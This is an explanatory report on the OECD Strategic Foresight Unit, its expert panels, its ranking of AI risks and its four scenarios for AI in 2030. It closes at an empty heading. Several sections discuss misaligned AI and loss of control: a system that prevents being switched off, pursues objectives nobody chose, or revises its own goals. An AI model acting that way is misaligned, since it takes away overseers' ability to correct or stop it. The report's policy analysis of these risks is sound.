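# The OECD Strategic Foresight Unit and its scenarios for the future of AI

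## What is the Strategic Foresight Unit and how does it work?

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. Governments use it to compare their policies, look for answers to shared problems and coordinate what they do at home and abroad.

The Strategic Foresight Unit is a small team in the office of the OECD Secretary-General. It helps OECD staff and member governments think through several possible futures before they commit to a policy, a practice called strategic foresight. AI is one of its subjects, and in February 2026 the OECD published the unit's four scenarios for AI in 2030.

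### The unit, the AI division and GPAI

In *Strategic Foresight in Geopolitics*, a talk to an EU advisory body, the unit's current head, Kierzenkowski (2026), named three priorities: improving foresight inside the OECD, helping governments build their own, and applying foresight to the OECD's priorities and to global policy debates. The talk also covered other projects that the unit's small team has to handle alongside AI, including a study of the future of gold, supported by Switzerland and the United Kingdom, work on how to govern attempts to cool the climate, and a year-long training programme for public officials.

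Most of the OECD's work on AI policy happens outside the Strategic Foresight Unit. The Division on AI and Emerging Digital Technologies (the AI division), part of the Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, runs OECD.AI, the organisation's online platform for AI policy. Both the unit and the AI division are made up of OECD staff. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) is a partnership of governments that has merged with the AI work of OECD member countries.

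The unit supplies the foresight method, and other OECD teams supply much of the subject knowledge and the route to member governments. *Anticipating and managing emerging global transformations*, the OECD's page on its foresight work on AI and biotechnology, describes a partnership between the unit and the directorates for science and for public governance. Member countries oversee the results through the committees responsible for each subject. The unit and OECD.AI also jointly run the Expert Group on AI Futures, a panel of outside specialists. The 2026 scenarios were another joint project. According to *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty of the unit drafted the paper with three people from the AI division.

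### Two heads and a group of advisers

Futures work at the OECD is older than the unit. *Global Scenarios 2035* (Cass-Beggs, Markle and colleagues, 2021) traces it from studies of the economy, the environment and society in the 1960s and 1970s to the International Futures Programme of 1990.

Duncan Cass-Beggs joined the OECD as Counsellor for Strategic Foresight in December 2016, after serving as Director of Strategic Foresight at Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian federal government's foresight organisation. According to the OECD profile *Duncan Cass-Beggs*, the new counsellor's mandate was to strengthen foresight across the organisation and bring a stronger future focus to global dialogue. Rafał Kierzenkowski, an economist, has headed the unit since January 2023. According to the OECD, Kierzenkowski joined in 2007, worked on the economies of France, Poland, the United Kingdom and others,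 and became Deputy Chief of Staff in the Secretary-General's office in March 2018.

The first of these heads came from a specialist foresight organisation and the second from the Secretary-General's own staff. The unit's own research bears on what that difference might mean. For *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice*, Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery (2022) interviewed people at established foresight bodies in Canada, Finland, Singapore and elsewhere, and concluded that such bodies need both support from senior decision makers and enough independence to present them with uncomfortable scenarios. A unit in the Secretary-General's office has access to a senior decision maker almost by definition. Its independence is harder to judge from outside, because it depends on what a Secretary-General who answers to member governments is willing to hear and publish.

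On 6 February 2025, Secretary-General Mathias Cormann announced an Expert Group on Strategic Foresight. Kierzenkowski chairs it with Aaron Maniam of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. The ten other members include Denmark's tech ambassador and a foresight lead from Sitra, the Finnish innovation fund. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on Strategic Foresight*, the group advises on emerging topics and methods. The McGuinness Institute, a New Zealand think tank whose founder is a member, describes the group's support for the unit as informal. The group is easy to confuse with the Expert Group on AI Futures because Cormann announced it at a conference on safe and ethical AI.

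### The Government Foresight Community

The unit also convenes the Government Foresight Community, a network dating from 2014 of people who do foresight for governments and international organisations. Members meet at OECD headquarters every October, by invitation only because space is limited. There are also online seminars and, each spring, a virtual day that anyone can join.

The OECD counted more than 700 foresight professionals in the network on its page in April 2025, and more than 1,100 by 2026. It gave the number of countries as "50+" both times, so the growth may have come mostly from new people in countries that already took part, or from a looser way of counting. Neither membership count measures how many members are active. Nearly 200 people attended the online annual meeting in October 2021.

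The 31 breakout groups listed in the OECD's (2021) summary of that meeting give a fair idea of what members exchange. Finnish officials explained how they were remodelling their government's long-running report on the future, and someone from the UK Space Agency spoke on why foresight products fail. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures research network, argued for starting work on global governance of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). In other sessions, members analysed each other's problems. They complained that economists and forecasters in their own organisations doubted the value of foresight, that ministers lose interest in anything beyond the political cycle, and that some institutions practise "foresight washing", commissioning the work to impress people and then ignoring it.

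The OECD calls the community an informal network. Its work is voluntary, and it cannot make a government run a foresight exercise, adopt a method or act on a result. Any influence it has must come from officials who persuade their colleagues at home. The 2021 meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not say who said it, and the OECD warned readers not to take the meeting summary as the position of any member.

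### From scanning to testing a policy

The OECD's *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019), a guide for senior officials, distinguishes foresight from forecasting in a footnote. A forecaster uses evidence and probability to look for the one correct version of the future, while a foresight practitioner works with several plausible futures, chosen because they are useful for designing policies that will hold up.

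The work begins with horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of change through desk research, expert surveys and existing studies of the future. Practitioners then group what they find into drivers of change. In *Global Scenarios 2035*, the drivers include the shift of power from West to East and the rise of technology companies with country-like powers. Practitioners build scenarios from the drivers whose course is most uncertain, and each scenario contradicts an assumption planners tend to make without noticing. Finally, they test an existing or proposed policy against each scenario, asking whether it would still work and what a government could do now so that it would.

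An example from the 2021 meeting shows the last two steps. The unit was preparing material for governments that wanted to test their net-zero emissions plans. One baseline assumption was that electric vehicles would make up 30% of new truck sales by 2030. The unit set this against a disruption in which electric trucks and buses became as cheap to own as conventional ones by the mid-2020s, and cheaper alternative fuels arrived some 15 years early. A transport plan built on the baseline could then leave a country short of charging stations and suitable ports. Even planners who don't expect the breakthrough can see that their plan would fail if it happened, and can ask what it would cost to keep the option of building faster.

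Unlike a forecast, a scenario that never comes true has not failed by the standards of the people who wrote it. Participants in 2021 said that audiences often ask for an example of a prediction that came true, and they called the question "a bit of a red-herring". That is partly fair, but a foresight team whose scenarios can't be proven wrong could work for years without learning whether they cover the right possibilities. Prítyi and colleagues report that the Estonian parliament's Foresight Centre addresses this by returning to old studies after some years and comparing them with what happened.

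A government still needs some probabilities to decide where to spend its money, because preparing for ten futures costs more than preparing for two. The unit seems to accept this, because it also runs collective forecasting exercises, which the OECD says should help governments assess how likely different changes are and set priorities. In the 2026 talk, Kierzenkowski presented two newer techniques. One pools many people's estimates of whether an event will occur. The other uses generative AI and live information to produce probabilities, which analysts monitor for sudden changes.

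### The toolkit and its 25 disruptions

In January 2025 the OECD published the *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy*, which officials can use to apply the method themselves. In its five-step process, users challenge their assumptions, create scenarios, stress-test their strategies and draw up a plan of action. The toolkit also includes guides for workshop facilitators and research on 25 possible disruptions between 2030 and 2050, which the OECD stresses are hypothetical and not predictions. The disruptions grew at least partly out of the net-zero exercise, since rising authoritarianism, carbon capture breakthroughs and well-being economies were also on the unit's 2021 list.

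The entry for each disruption gives the context, evidence that something like it is emerging, and a description of the possible future. It then offers two sets of policy options, one for governments living through the disruption and one for governments today. Kierzenkowski calls the first set speculative and says that OECD research supports the second. The distinction is useful because a minister could otherwise mistake speculation for tested advice.

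An Australian library record of the *Strategic foresight toolkit for resilient public policy* lists artificial intelligence as a separate technology topic, alongside the related topics of virtual worlds, misinformation and disinformation, and "tech titans". *Tech Titans*, an earlier OECD card from the net-zero project, covers the last topic more fully. It describes a future in which a few global technology companies supply everything from health monitoring to shopping and provide services such as education and security. The data they collect keeps them ahead of rivals, and governments can no longer stop them from merging. A ministry that relies on competition law to keep AI companies in check would have to ask how much of its strategy would still work in that future.

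Five government partners piloted the toolkit. According to the publisher's own description in the library record, it enabled governments and organisations to carry out rigorous foresight processes and make their long-term strategies more resilient. It is hard to establish that a strategy for 2040 is resilient, and the pilots are better evidence that officials can complete the process than that it improved their policies.

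### *Global Scenarios 2035*

The unit had earlier applied the method to the OECD itself. In 2021 the organisation was 60 years old and Angel Gurría was about to step down as its Secretary-General. He wrote in the preface to *Global Scenarios 2035* that the report was meant to inform reflection on the OECD's future. The unit scanned for forces that could disrupt global collaboration over the following 15 years and drafted scenarios with other OECD directorates. It then took them to the Government Foresight Community, whose October 2020 meeting drew over 200 people, according to the OECD.

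It produced three scenarios. In Multitrack World, countries have split into clusters with separate digital systems, and few companies or civil society groups can work across them. This challenges the assumption that globalisation will continue, or that OECD countries will at least end up in the same bloc. In Virtual Worlds, most human interaction takes place on a shared virtual reality platform that technology companies supply and states regulate, so the companies are no longer minor players in diplomacy. In Vulnerable World, the scenario most relevant to AI, innovation has brought greenhouse gas emissions under control and met basic material needs, but it has also produced dangers that a single actor with modest resources could set off. This challenges the assumption that the world can get by with limited cooperation, as it did with nuclear weapons, where only a few actors had to show restraint.

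Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite an unnamed expert's estimate of a one in six chance of self-inflicted human extinction this century. Their examples of novel risks include engineered pandemics, a chain reaction of satellite collisions, and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals do not match those of humans. They write that "humanity could lose control of its future trajectory" if machines surpassed the human brain at learning without supervision and at improving themselves, and that no existing safeguard guarantees that superintelligent systems would share human values. In the scenario, countries race for AI supremacy while political division keeps them from agreeing on global safeguards.

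It was unusual for an economic organisation to publish this in 2021, well before ChatGPT set off the public debate. The subject also came up at that October's meeting of the Government Foresight Community. Cass-Beggs moderated a panel on existential risk with the philosopher Toby Ord, and participants worked through a future in which artificial general intelligence and bioengineered diseases had pushed such threats to the top of the policy agenda.

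The report ends with possible actions for the OECD, including an "OECD body for existential risks" and a committee to speak for future generations. Cass-Beggs and colleagues describe these as preliminary ideas to provoke reflection. Member governments had not agreed to any of them, and the report does not assign probabilities to its scenarios. The report is evidence that the unit thought loss of control over AI was worth planning for, but not that the OECD's members shared that view.

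### How foresight practitioners use AI themselves

AI is also changing the unit's own field. In mid-2025 the OECD and the World Economic Forum surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries. The Forum published the results in *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), to which Kierzenkowski and Piret Tõnurist contributed for the OECD. Two-thirds of respondents already used AI in their work. Of those users, 69% applied it to analysing or clustering trends, 63% to developing scenarios and 60% to horizon scanning, but only 10% to testing policies.

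Most of this use was modest. The majority of respondents used AI to gather and summarise material, which sped up their work by about 10–15%. Some also used it to propose scenarios or criticise drafts, and very few had built it into their whole process with tools of their own. Asked about benefits, 39% named time saved and 12% named new ideas. The most common complaint, at 30%, was that the output was unreliable, shallow or unoriginal. Respondents also said that systems trained on existing knowledge struggle to identify unlikely events and possible disruptions. This is a serious objection in foresight work, but it applies to the tools of mid-2025, which are now several generations old.

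In the private sector, 93% of respondents said they had the relevant skills, compared with 59% in academia, 57% in civil society and 53% in government. Public servants also said confidentiality rules keep them from putting internal documents into AI tools. Only 27% of the people using AI said their organisation had formal ethical guidelines for it.

The sample supports only limited conclusions. The respondents came from the OECD's Government Foresight Community, the Forum's Global Foresight Network and the network of the Dubai Future Foundation, so they already belonged to international foresight circles, and those interested in AI were perhaps more likely to answer. The paper gives no response rate and no number of respondents per sector. The private sector's 93% could mean 14 people out of 15 or 56 out of 60, and the gap between business and government, which the paper presents as a main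 finding, is much less reliable in the first case.

They also infer that experience with AI raises people's opinion of it, which goes further than the data. Among people with experience of AI in foresight, 43% called it essential or highly useful, compared with 16% of those without. Experience may explain the gap, but people who expect little from AI are also less likely to take it up, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. The resulting advice that public-sector teams experiment more may still be sound for other reasons, such as non-users' limited idea of what AI could do for them.

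## Which AI risks and benefits did the OECD's experts put first?

In 2023 the OECD brought together outside specialists to help it decide which of AI's possible risks and benefits governments should prioritize. It drew on their scores and discussions for a report published in November 2024. The report names ten priority risks, including cyberattacks, disinformation and AI systems whose objectives don't match human intentions. It also names ten benefits, such as faster scientific progress, and ten policies.

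### The Expert Group on AI Futures

The experts made up the Expert Group on AI Futures, which grew partly out of the unit's earlier interest in existential risk. In October 2022, the unit and the OECD.AI team held a closed workshop on future dangers from AI with a few experts from industry and academia. The workshop was part of an initiative called "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks" (OECD, 2023).

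ChatGPT came out the next month, and the G7 then asked the OECD to promote international cooperation on generative AI, which produces text and images. At a roundtable on 31 May 2023, the two teams were already drawing on the new group's co-chairs and prospective members, according to the OECD's *Generative AI Expert Meeting May 2023 Summary* (2023).

In a note on the group's purpose, the OECD wrote that policy discussions often covered existing challenges, while the long-term implications of rapidly advancing AI remained largely unknown. It also reported a "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), despite differing views on how likely it is, but there was less agreement among the group's own members.

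The experts first met on 13 July 2023. In its summary of that meeting, the OECD (2023) counted 54 members from at least 21 countries, and by June 2024 there were more than 65. The co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who directs the Centre for Human-Compatible AI; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. Staff from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta took part in the first meeting, as did people from the digital rights group Access Now and the AI Now Institute. Toby Ord and other researchers on existential risk also attended, along with Cass-Beggs, who no longer headed the unit.

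The group was part of a wider network of experts run by the OECD.AI team, and one of the team's analysts, Jamie Berryhill, presented the survey results. Hamish Hobbs of the unit turned the results into possible futures, and his colleague Kierzenkowski later led a forecasting exercise. The group's role was advisory. OECD staff planned to revise the draft report after members had commented and then send it to the Working Party on AI Governance, a body of government delegates, for review before publication.

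### How 131 items became three lists of ten

OECD staff compiled the survey from their own research and earlier events, and members suggested and checked items. The survey listed 131 items, made up of 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. From August 2023, members scored each item from 0 to 10 on two scales, which the OECD explains in its summary of the September meetings.

The first scale measured how important it was for governments to focus on the item. Members had to weigh both the size of the possible effects and their probability. A score of 8 meant the item was among the most important issues for governments and the international community, and a 10 meant it was the most important of all.

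The second was actionability, which members judged by how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve, assuming political will existed and preferably looking 10 to 20 years ahead. A score of 10 meant that those countries, acting alone, could almost certainly remove the risk, secure the benefit or implement the solution almost entirely. A 5 meant that success might be partial or require unusual amounts of money or global collaboration.

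The OECD plotted the items on a chart with four quadrants. It called items that scored high on both importance and actionability "low-hanging fruit", later renamed "policy opportunities". Important items with low actionability needed "heightened attention". Several members worried that readers would mistake low actionability for low priority, when it only meant that the problem looked hard to act on. The OECD agreed to explain this. It also calculated the variance of each item's scores to measure how much members disagreed.

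By June 2024 the numbers had changed to 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options, six fewer items in all. The OECD probably merged or dropped some that overlapped. Its summary of the June meeting describes the final lists as the ten "most important" items of each kind, which suggests that how actionable an item was played little or no part in the final selection.

### From the survey to scenarios for governments

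Hobbs took the items that the early results placed in the top fifth for importance and the upper half for actionability, and drew from them a set of desirable futures and a set of undesirable ones. In the desirable futures, governments control the training and release of high-risk models, good technical tools for safety exist, countries cooperate and many people share the benefits. In the undesirable futures, nobody governs the high-risk models, criminals and other malicious actors often misuse AI, and international competition drives a "race to the bottom" on safety. On 9 November 2023, members worked through scenarios based on these ideas, looking for policies that would lead towards the desirable futures and away from the undesirable ones.

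These futures differ much more in how well governments and companies behave than in what AI can do. This makes them useful for finding policies, but they leave out much of the uncertainty, because a safety regime that works for modest systems might fail for much stronger ones. In June 2024 one member suggested adding "mediocre futures", in which a few AI abilities improve dramatically while familiar flaws remain, such as language models inventing facts. In March 2025, according to the OECD (2025), the group discussed four possible levels of AI progress, an early step towards the 2030 scenarios.

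The expert group's scenarios had reached senior officials before that. On 15 and 16 October 2024, the OECD's Global Strategy Group, where governments discuss the organisation's long-term direction, held a meeting co-chaired by Canada and Greece. The subject was *Futures of Global AI Governance*, which was also the title of the background note. The expert group's scenarios were a "key input", according to the OECD summary of that group's November 2024 meeting.

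The meeting had two parts (OECD, 2024). OECD members first discussed global governance with countries seeking to join, GPAI members, other non-members, and representatives of business and trade unions. OECD members then considered what the scenarios implied for the OECD itself. For each scenario, participants discussed how AI innovation could support sustainable development, productivity, workers and social cohesion, and how to keep markets competitive while global power shifts.

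The focus on emerging and developing economies addressed a concern expert group members had raised in 2023 that the OECD would set the standards and poorer countries would have to accept them. The OECD reports that the meeting produced "actionable insights" and helped shape its strategy, but doesn't name any of the insights. Although the meeting is good evidence that participants considered the scenarios, it is weak evidence that the scenarios changed any government's views.

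### The November 2024 report

The OECD published *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* on 14 November 2024. The table follows the order in the OECD's summary, *AI's potential futures*, which numbers the entries but gives no scores. The three columns are separate lists, so a policy does not necessarily address the risk beside it.

| | Benefits | Risks | Policy priorities |
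|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster scientific breakthroughs | Sophisticated cyberattacks | Clear rules, especially on liability |
| 2 | Economic growth and productivity | Manipulation and disinformation | Bans or limits on harmful uses ("red lines") |
| 3 | Less poverty and inequality | Competitive races | Disclosure by developers |
| 4 | Progress on global problems such as climate change | Misaligned objectives | Risk management throughout a system's life |
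| 5 | Better decisions and forecasts | Excessive concentration of power | Action against competitive races |
| 6 | Better production and distribution of information | Incidents and disasters in critical systems | Investment in safety research |
| 7 | Better healthcare and education | Invasive surveillance | Preparation of workers for disruption |
| 8 | Better jobs | Governments unable to keep up | A stronger civil society |
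| 9 | Empowered citizens and civil society | Opaque systems and weak accountability | Action against excessive concentration of power |
| 10 | Transparent, accountable institutions | Greater inequality | Policies aimed at specific benefits |

Inequality appears among both the risks and the benefits because AI could widen or narrow it, depending on who receives the economic gains. The OECD cites estimates of those gains ranging from a 1–7% rise in global GDP by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over several decades. The higher estimate assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), the development the experts found hardest to agree on.

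The report describes what AI could do in 2024, when the OECD still wrote that it was "beginning to show potential in healthcare and climate action". The first risk on the list has since become easier to document. The OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incidents monitor, summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. AI had helped less skilled attackers write malware and move from one machine to another inside a network. Accounts caught by one company can't show how common such attacks are, but they support the 2024 reasoning that AI would reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

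### Misaligned objectives and loss of control

According to the OECD, AI systems can be misaligned because developers struggle to specify objectives that fully match what people intend and value. *AI's potential futures* gives the example of a system that screens job applications, learns from past hiring decisions and repeats the discrimination in them. The OECD expects such mismatches to matter more as AI becomes more autonomous and more embedded in the economy, with "possible catastrophic consequences".

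The example is very different from the catastrophe, because an employer who finds that a screening tool is biased can switch it off. People who worry about losing control of AI have in mind a system that could prevent this, or one that society depends on so heavily that nobody dares to try. The OECD also introduces all ten risks as "present today", which is true of biased hiring tools but was a strange description of loss of control in 2024.

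The cautious wording may reflect disagreement within the group. At the June 2024 meeting, several members wanted to study what governments should do if AGI arrived by 2027 or sooner, including how people could keep control of it. Others thought AGI already received too much attention, and one said large technology companies often drove the discussion to raise money. Another proposed starting with the risks that had the best empirical support. As a compromise, the co-chairs suggested a study that would explain each side of the loss-of-control debate to policymakers.

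The disagreement remained when the group met on the day the report came out. DeMello reports in *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* that some participants were concerned about loss of human control, but most hesitated to make it a near-term priority. This account comes from the company of one member, Daniel Faggella, and gives no vote count, but it fits the OECD's own summaries.

The OECD recommends that governments fund research on aligning AI with human values, explaining how systems reach their outputs, and evaluating them for dangerous capabilities. It also recommends that organisations assess possible harms before deployment and monitor their systems afterwards. These measures would be useful whichever side is right about AGI. But they don't cover what a government should do if the research doesn't produce an answer in time, which a government that takes loss of control seriously would need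 to plan for.

### Red lines

The OECD's second policy priority is explicit bans on "red line" applications, such as those that people could use to violate human rights severely or that are prone to misuse. The human rights criterion is fairly clear, but "prone to misuse" could cover almost any capable general-purpose system, since people can use a good chatbot for fraud as well as for homework. A legislator would need a much narrower definition.

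The OECD's red lines also apply to uses, which limits how far they can address misalignment. A regulator can ban police from using a certain kind of facial recognition and punish them if they do. But when a system pursues an objective nobody chose, there may be no banned use to punish. A ban covering this case would have to apply to what a system can do or how it behaves in tests.

According to *OECD expert group maps future AI landscape*, PPC Land's trade-press account of the report, the experts considered recent policy progress insufficient, including the EU's AI Act, the G7's Hiroshima process and various national strategies. Red lines would need international coordination, because otherwise developers could move to the country with the weakest rules.

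At the November 2024 meeting, one expert called red lines timely because the first provisions of the AI Act would apply from February 2025 and officials would then have to work out what they covered. The expert also warned that bans could block useful applications. Members considered a GPAI proposal to identify red lines for high-risk industries that were technically achievable and politically feasible, but they mostly preferred to work on scenarios, where they thought the group had an advantage over other bodies. Campaigners continued to push for red lines elsewhere. The Future Society co-presented a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, according to its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

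### Races and the concentration of power

Competitive races and excessive concentration of power each appear twice in the report, once as a risk and once as a policy priority. The OECD argues that companies and countries afraid of falling behind in a race will test their systems too little and release them too early. Its proposed remedy is cooperation on global safety standards. That fits poorly with the survey's definition of actionability, which covered only what like-minded countries could do. Those countries can't by themselves solve the problem of a race that includes China, which is not an OECD member.

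The OECD is concerned that a few companies in a few countries control the computing capacity needed to train the most advanced models. It adds that some experts believe these companies or their governments could use this control to gain political power, and even to impose authoritarian rule. It recommends fair competition, better-equipped regulators and publicly available technology.

Early survey results showed particular agreement on controlling dangerous models and preventing concentrations of power, two aims that can conflict. At the first meeting, some members defended open-source models as a way to stop companies from monopolising the technology, while others feared misuse and accidents if powerful models lacked controls. Strict control over releases would probably leave the strongest models with the companies that already have them. One member later suggested that providers of computing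 power could act like banks, which suspend an account when they see signs of fraud. The idea is clever, but it would give a new responsibility to another small set of companies. By November 2024, members had settled on judging openness case by case.

### What the ranking can and cannot show

The OECD chose the panel's members, who do not represent all AI experts or the public. The lists therefore show what an unusually varied and well-informed group thought in 2023 and 2024. They can't establish that disinformation is a bigger problem than a risk that narrowly missed the list, since the tenth and eleventh risks may have been only a fraction of a point apart.

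The method may also favour concerns that everyone shares. Suppose ten members score two risks. All ten give disinformation a 7, while five give loss of control a 10 and five give it a 2. Disinformation ranks higher, with an average of 7 against 6, even though half the panel considers loss of control the most important issue in the world. A list of ten risks leaves out this disagreement, which the variance would show (0 for disinformation, 16 for loss of control). The scale also has a ceiling, so someone who believed that AI had a 5% chance of killing most of humanity could score that risk only two points above an issue that was "among the most important".

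The evidence for such a bias in the result is mixed. Misaligned objectives and competitive races both made the list. Members had to consider magnitude as well as probability, so anyone who took a small chance of disaster seriously had good reason to score it highly. Some members suspected a bias in the other direction. They said that people favour what they already know, and that AI safety had scored well because it is easy to grasp. They thought this might also explain why risks had scored somewhat higher than benefits.

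The clearest omission is AI-assisted biological or chemical weapons, which have no entry of their own among the ten risks. In September 2023 Alistair Nolan of the OECD's science directorate had told the group's members that a model built to make chemicals less toxic could be reversed, with the help of public data, to make them more toxic. The unit had also named engineered pandemics as a threat in 2021. The omission may be a result of averaging scores, which would tend to lower the ranking of a severe but relatively unlikely harm, or the OECD may simply have included the risk under a broader heading.

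The OECD responded mainly by describing disagreements in words. It promised to show members its drafts so they could check that it presented each debate fairly. According to PPC Land, the finished report says that some experts consider fears about AI disinformation overblown. In November 2024, members were still asking how publications should deal with disagreement. One suggested showing the full distribution of answers, from which a minister would have learned much more about the ten risks than from the order of the list.

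The unit also planned to work with the forecasting company Hypermind to collect estimates of how likely the risks and benefits were. It would compare the experts' estimates with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction who need not know much about AI. The importance score had combined how likely an outcome was with how much it would matter. With separate estimates of likelihood, a government could see whether two members who disagree about loss of control disagree about how likely it is or about how bad it would be. Kierzenkowski presented the exercise to members in June 2024 as an experiment, because the OECD had not used the method before.

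## What could AI do by 2030, and how do the scenarios compare with events?

In March 2025, the Expert Group on AI Futures discussed four levels of AI progress, which grew into a working paper that the OECD published on 3 February 2026. In the paper, Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They used evidence up to October 2025 and concluded that they couldn't rule out any of the four. By November 2026, the best public models could complete software tasks more than twice as long as even the accelerating scenario implied for that date.

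### Nine interviews and no probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues drew on a literature review, trend data and interviews with nine experts in computer science and robotics. Eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, work at universities. The ninth, Jonas Sandbrink, works at the UK's AI Security Institute. None works for a company that builds the most advanced models. The Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the draft scenarios.

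The interviewers asked what the best AI systems would reliably do by 2030, what they would still fail to do and how much human help they would need. Most answers fitted the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues. But all nine interviewees thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some could imagine superintelligence by 2030, while others doubted that AI would match people even within several decades.

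Hobbs and colleagues say they give no probabilities because of this uncertainty. The experts' leaning towards the middle is the closest thing to a probability in the paper, but the executive summary, the part a busy minister is most likely to read, omits it.

### The four scenarios

If progress stalls, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025, although companies have made them easier to use and built them into more products. They still invent facts and lose track during long tasks. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to passenger aircraft, which became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. The main argument for a stall is that current methods may be close to their limits. For example, developers had been increasing the computing power they used to train models to reason about tenfold each year, and could probably not keep that up beyond 2026. Against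 this, researchers keep finding better algorithms. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, and progress would stall only if those gains stopped too.

If progress slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for well-defined computer tasks that take a person hours or days, and people still check its important decisions. The case for this scenario is largely financial. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times more computing power than the one before, so investors would have to pay far more each time for gains that may be shrinking. Investors were still willing to do so in 2025. Analysts expected the five highest-spending US companies to invest USD 736 billion over 2025 and 2026, though some of that would go towards running existing models.

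In the scenario where progress continues, AI systems carry out many month-long professional projects under broad human direction, as long as the work is entirely digital. They still can't learn continuously as people do, but they come close by keeping notes and being retrained often. In support of this scenario, one estimate suggests that developers could keep scaling until 2030, when a training run might use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's. Such a run could need 6 gigawatts of electricity, compared with the roughly 20 that all US data centres used at the time of the estimate. The main objection is that more computing power may not fix weaknesses such as poor continual learning.

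In the accelerating scenario, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities and can revise its own strategic goals. AI systems help build their successors, which speeds up progress further. Real AI systems had already improved some of the algorithms and chip designs used in AI development, but the evidence on whether AI speeds up programmers was mixed. Two studies using randomised trials found that AI tools made developers 26% and 30% faster. Another found that the tools slowed experienced developers by about 20%, even though they believed they were working faster. Faster coding may also do little to speed up AI development if researchers have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

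Each scenario has two variants in which abilities develop more unevenly. In "Digital-Only AI", for example, progress continues on most cognitive tasks but vision and robotics lag. The variants of the accelerating scenario are AGI and superintelligence. AGI here means AI that matches people at everything the OECD measures, including physical work. This is more demanding than the definition leading developers tend to use, which is AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. The main accelerating scenario, in which AI can do almost all professional work in digital environments, might already meet the developers' definition.

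### The capability scores

Hobbs and colleagues also give each scenario hypothetical 2030 scores on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The OECD published a test version of the indicators in mid-2025, based on what AI could do in late 2024.

| | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
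| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own reasoning and recognize what one doesn't know. The AGI variant scores 5 on every scale. The superintelligence variant scores above 5 on the first seven scales and 5 on the two physical ones.

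The scales are coarse. When progress slows, creativity and vision improve by less than one level, so their scores don't change. The starting point is also out of date. In the stall scenario, AI stops at about its 2025 level, but its scores are those of late 2024, so they don't reflect a year of rapid progress in reasoning models. The scores show which abilities Hobbs and colleagues expect to lag, but they are too coarse for a government to use to identify which scenario is happening.

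### From 137 minutes to 24 days

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a finer measure called the time horizon. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, records how long they take when they succeed, and then gives AI agents the same tasks. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take the professionals longer. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

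METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on its own. Agents usually finish much faster. An agent with a two-hour horizon also can't necessarily do everything a person can do in that time, because the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have answers that computers can check. The human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who already knows the project.

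For software, Hobbs and colleagues started from the 137-minute horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 and a doubling time of seven months, then varied the doubling rate by scenario.

| Scenario | Rule | Horizon in mid-2030 | In eight-hour working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | One more doubling | 4 hours | About half a day |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 6 |
| Continues | A doubling every 7 months | 24 days | About 73 |
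| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month | More than 90 |

The last column is needed because the paper counts a day as 24 hours. Eight doublings take 56 months, roughly the time from late 2025 to mid-2030, and turn 137 minutes into 35,072 minutes, or about 585 hours. That is 24 days of round-the-clock work, or more than three working months at eight hours a day. Hobbs and colleagues describe AI in this scenario as doing tasks that take a human "roughly a month", which is less than a third of the time their own arithmetic implies.

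The annex also contains a smaller error, giving GPT-5's time horizon as 217 minutes in the text but 137 in a table. METR reports about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, so the 217 probably came from running the hours and minutes together. The scenarios use the correct number.

The acceleration rate matters much more. Hobbs and colleagues call their 10% rate "relatively arbitrary" and say that the "Progress Accelerates" scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, or in 2034 if it came 3% faster.

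### What had happened by November 2026

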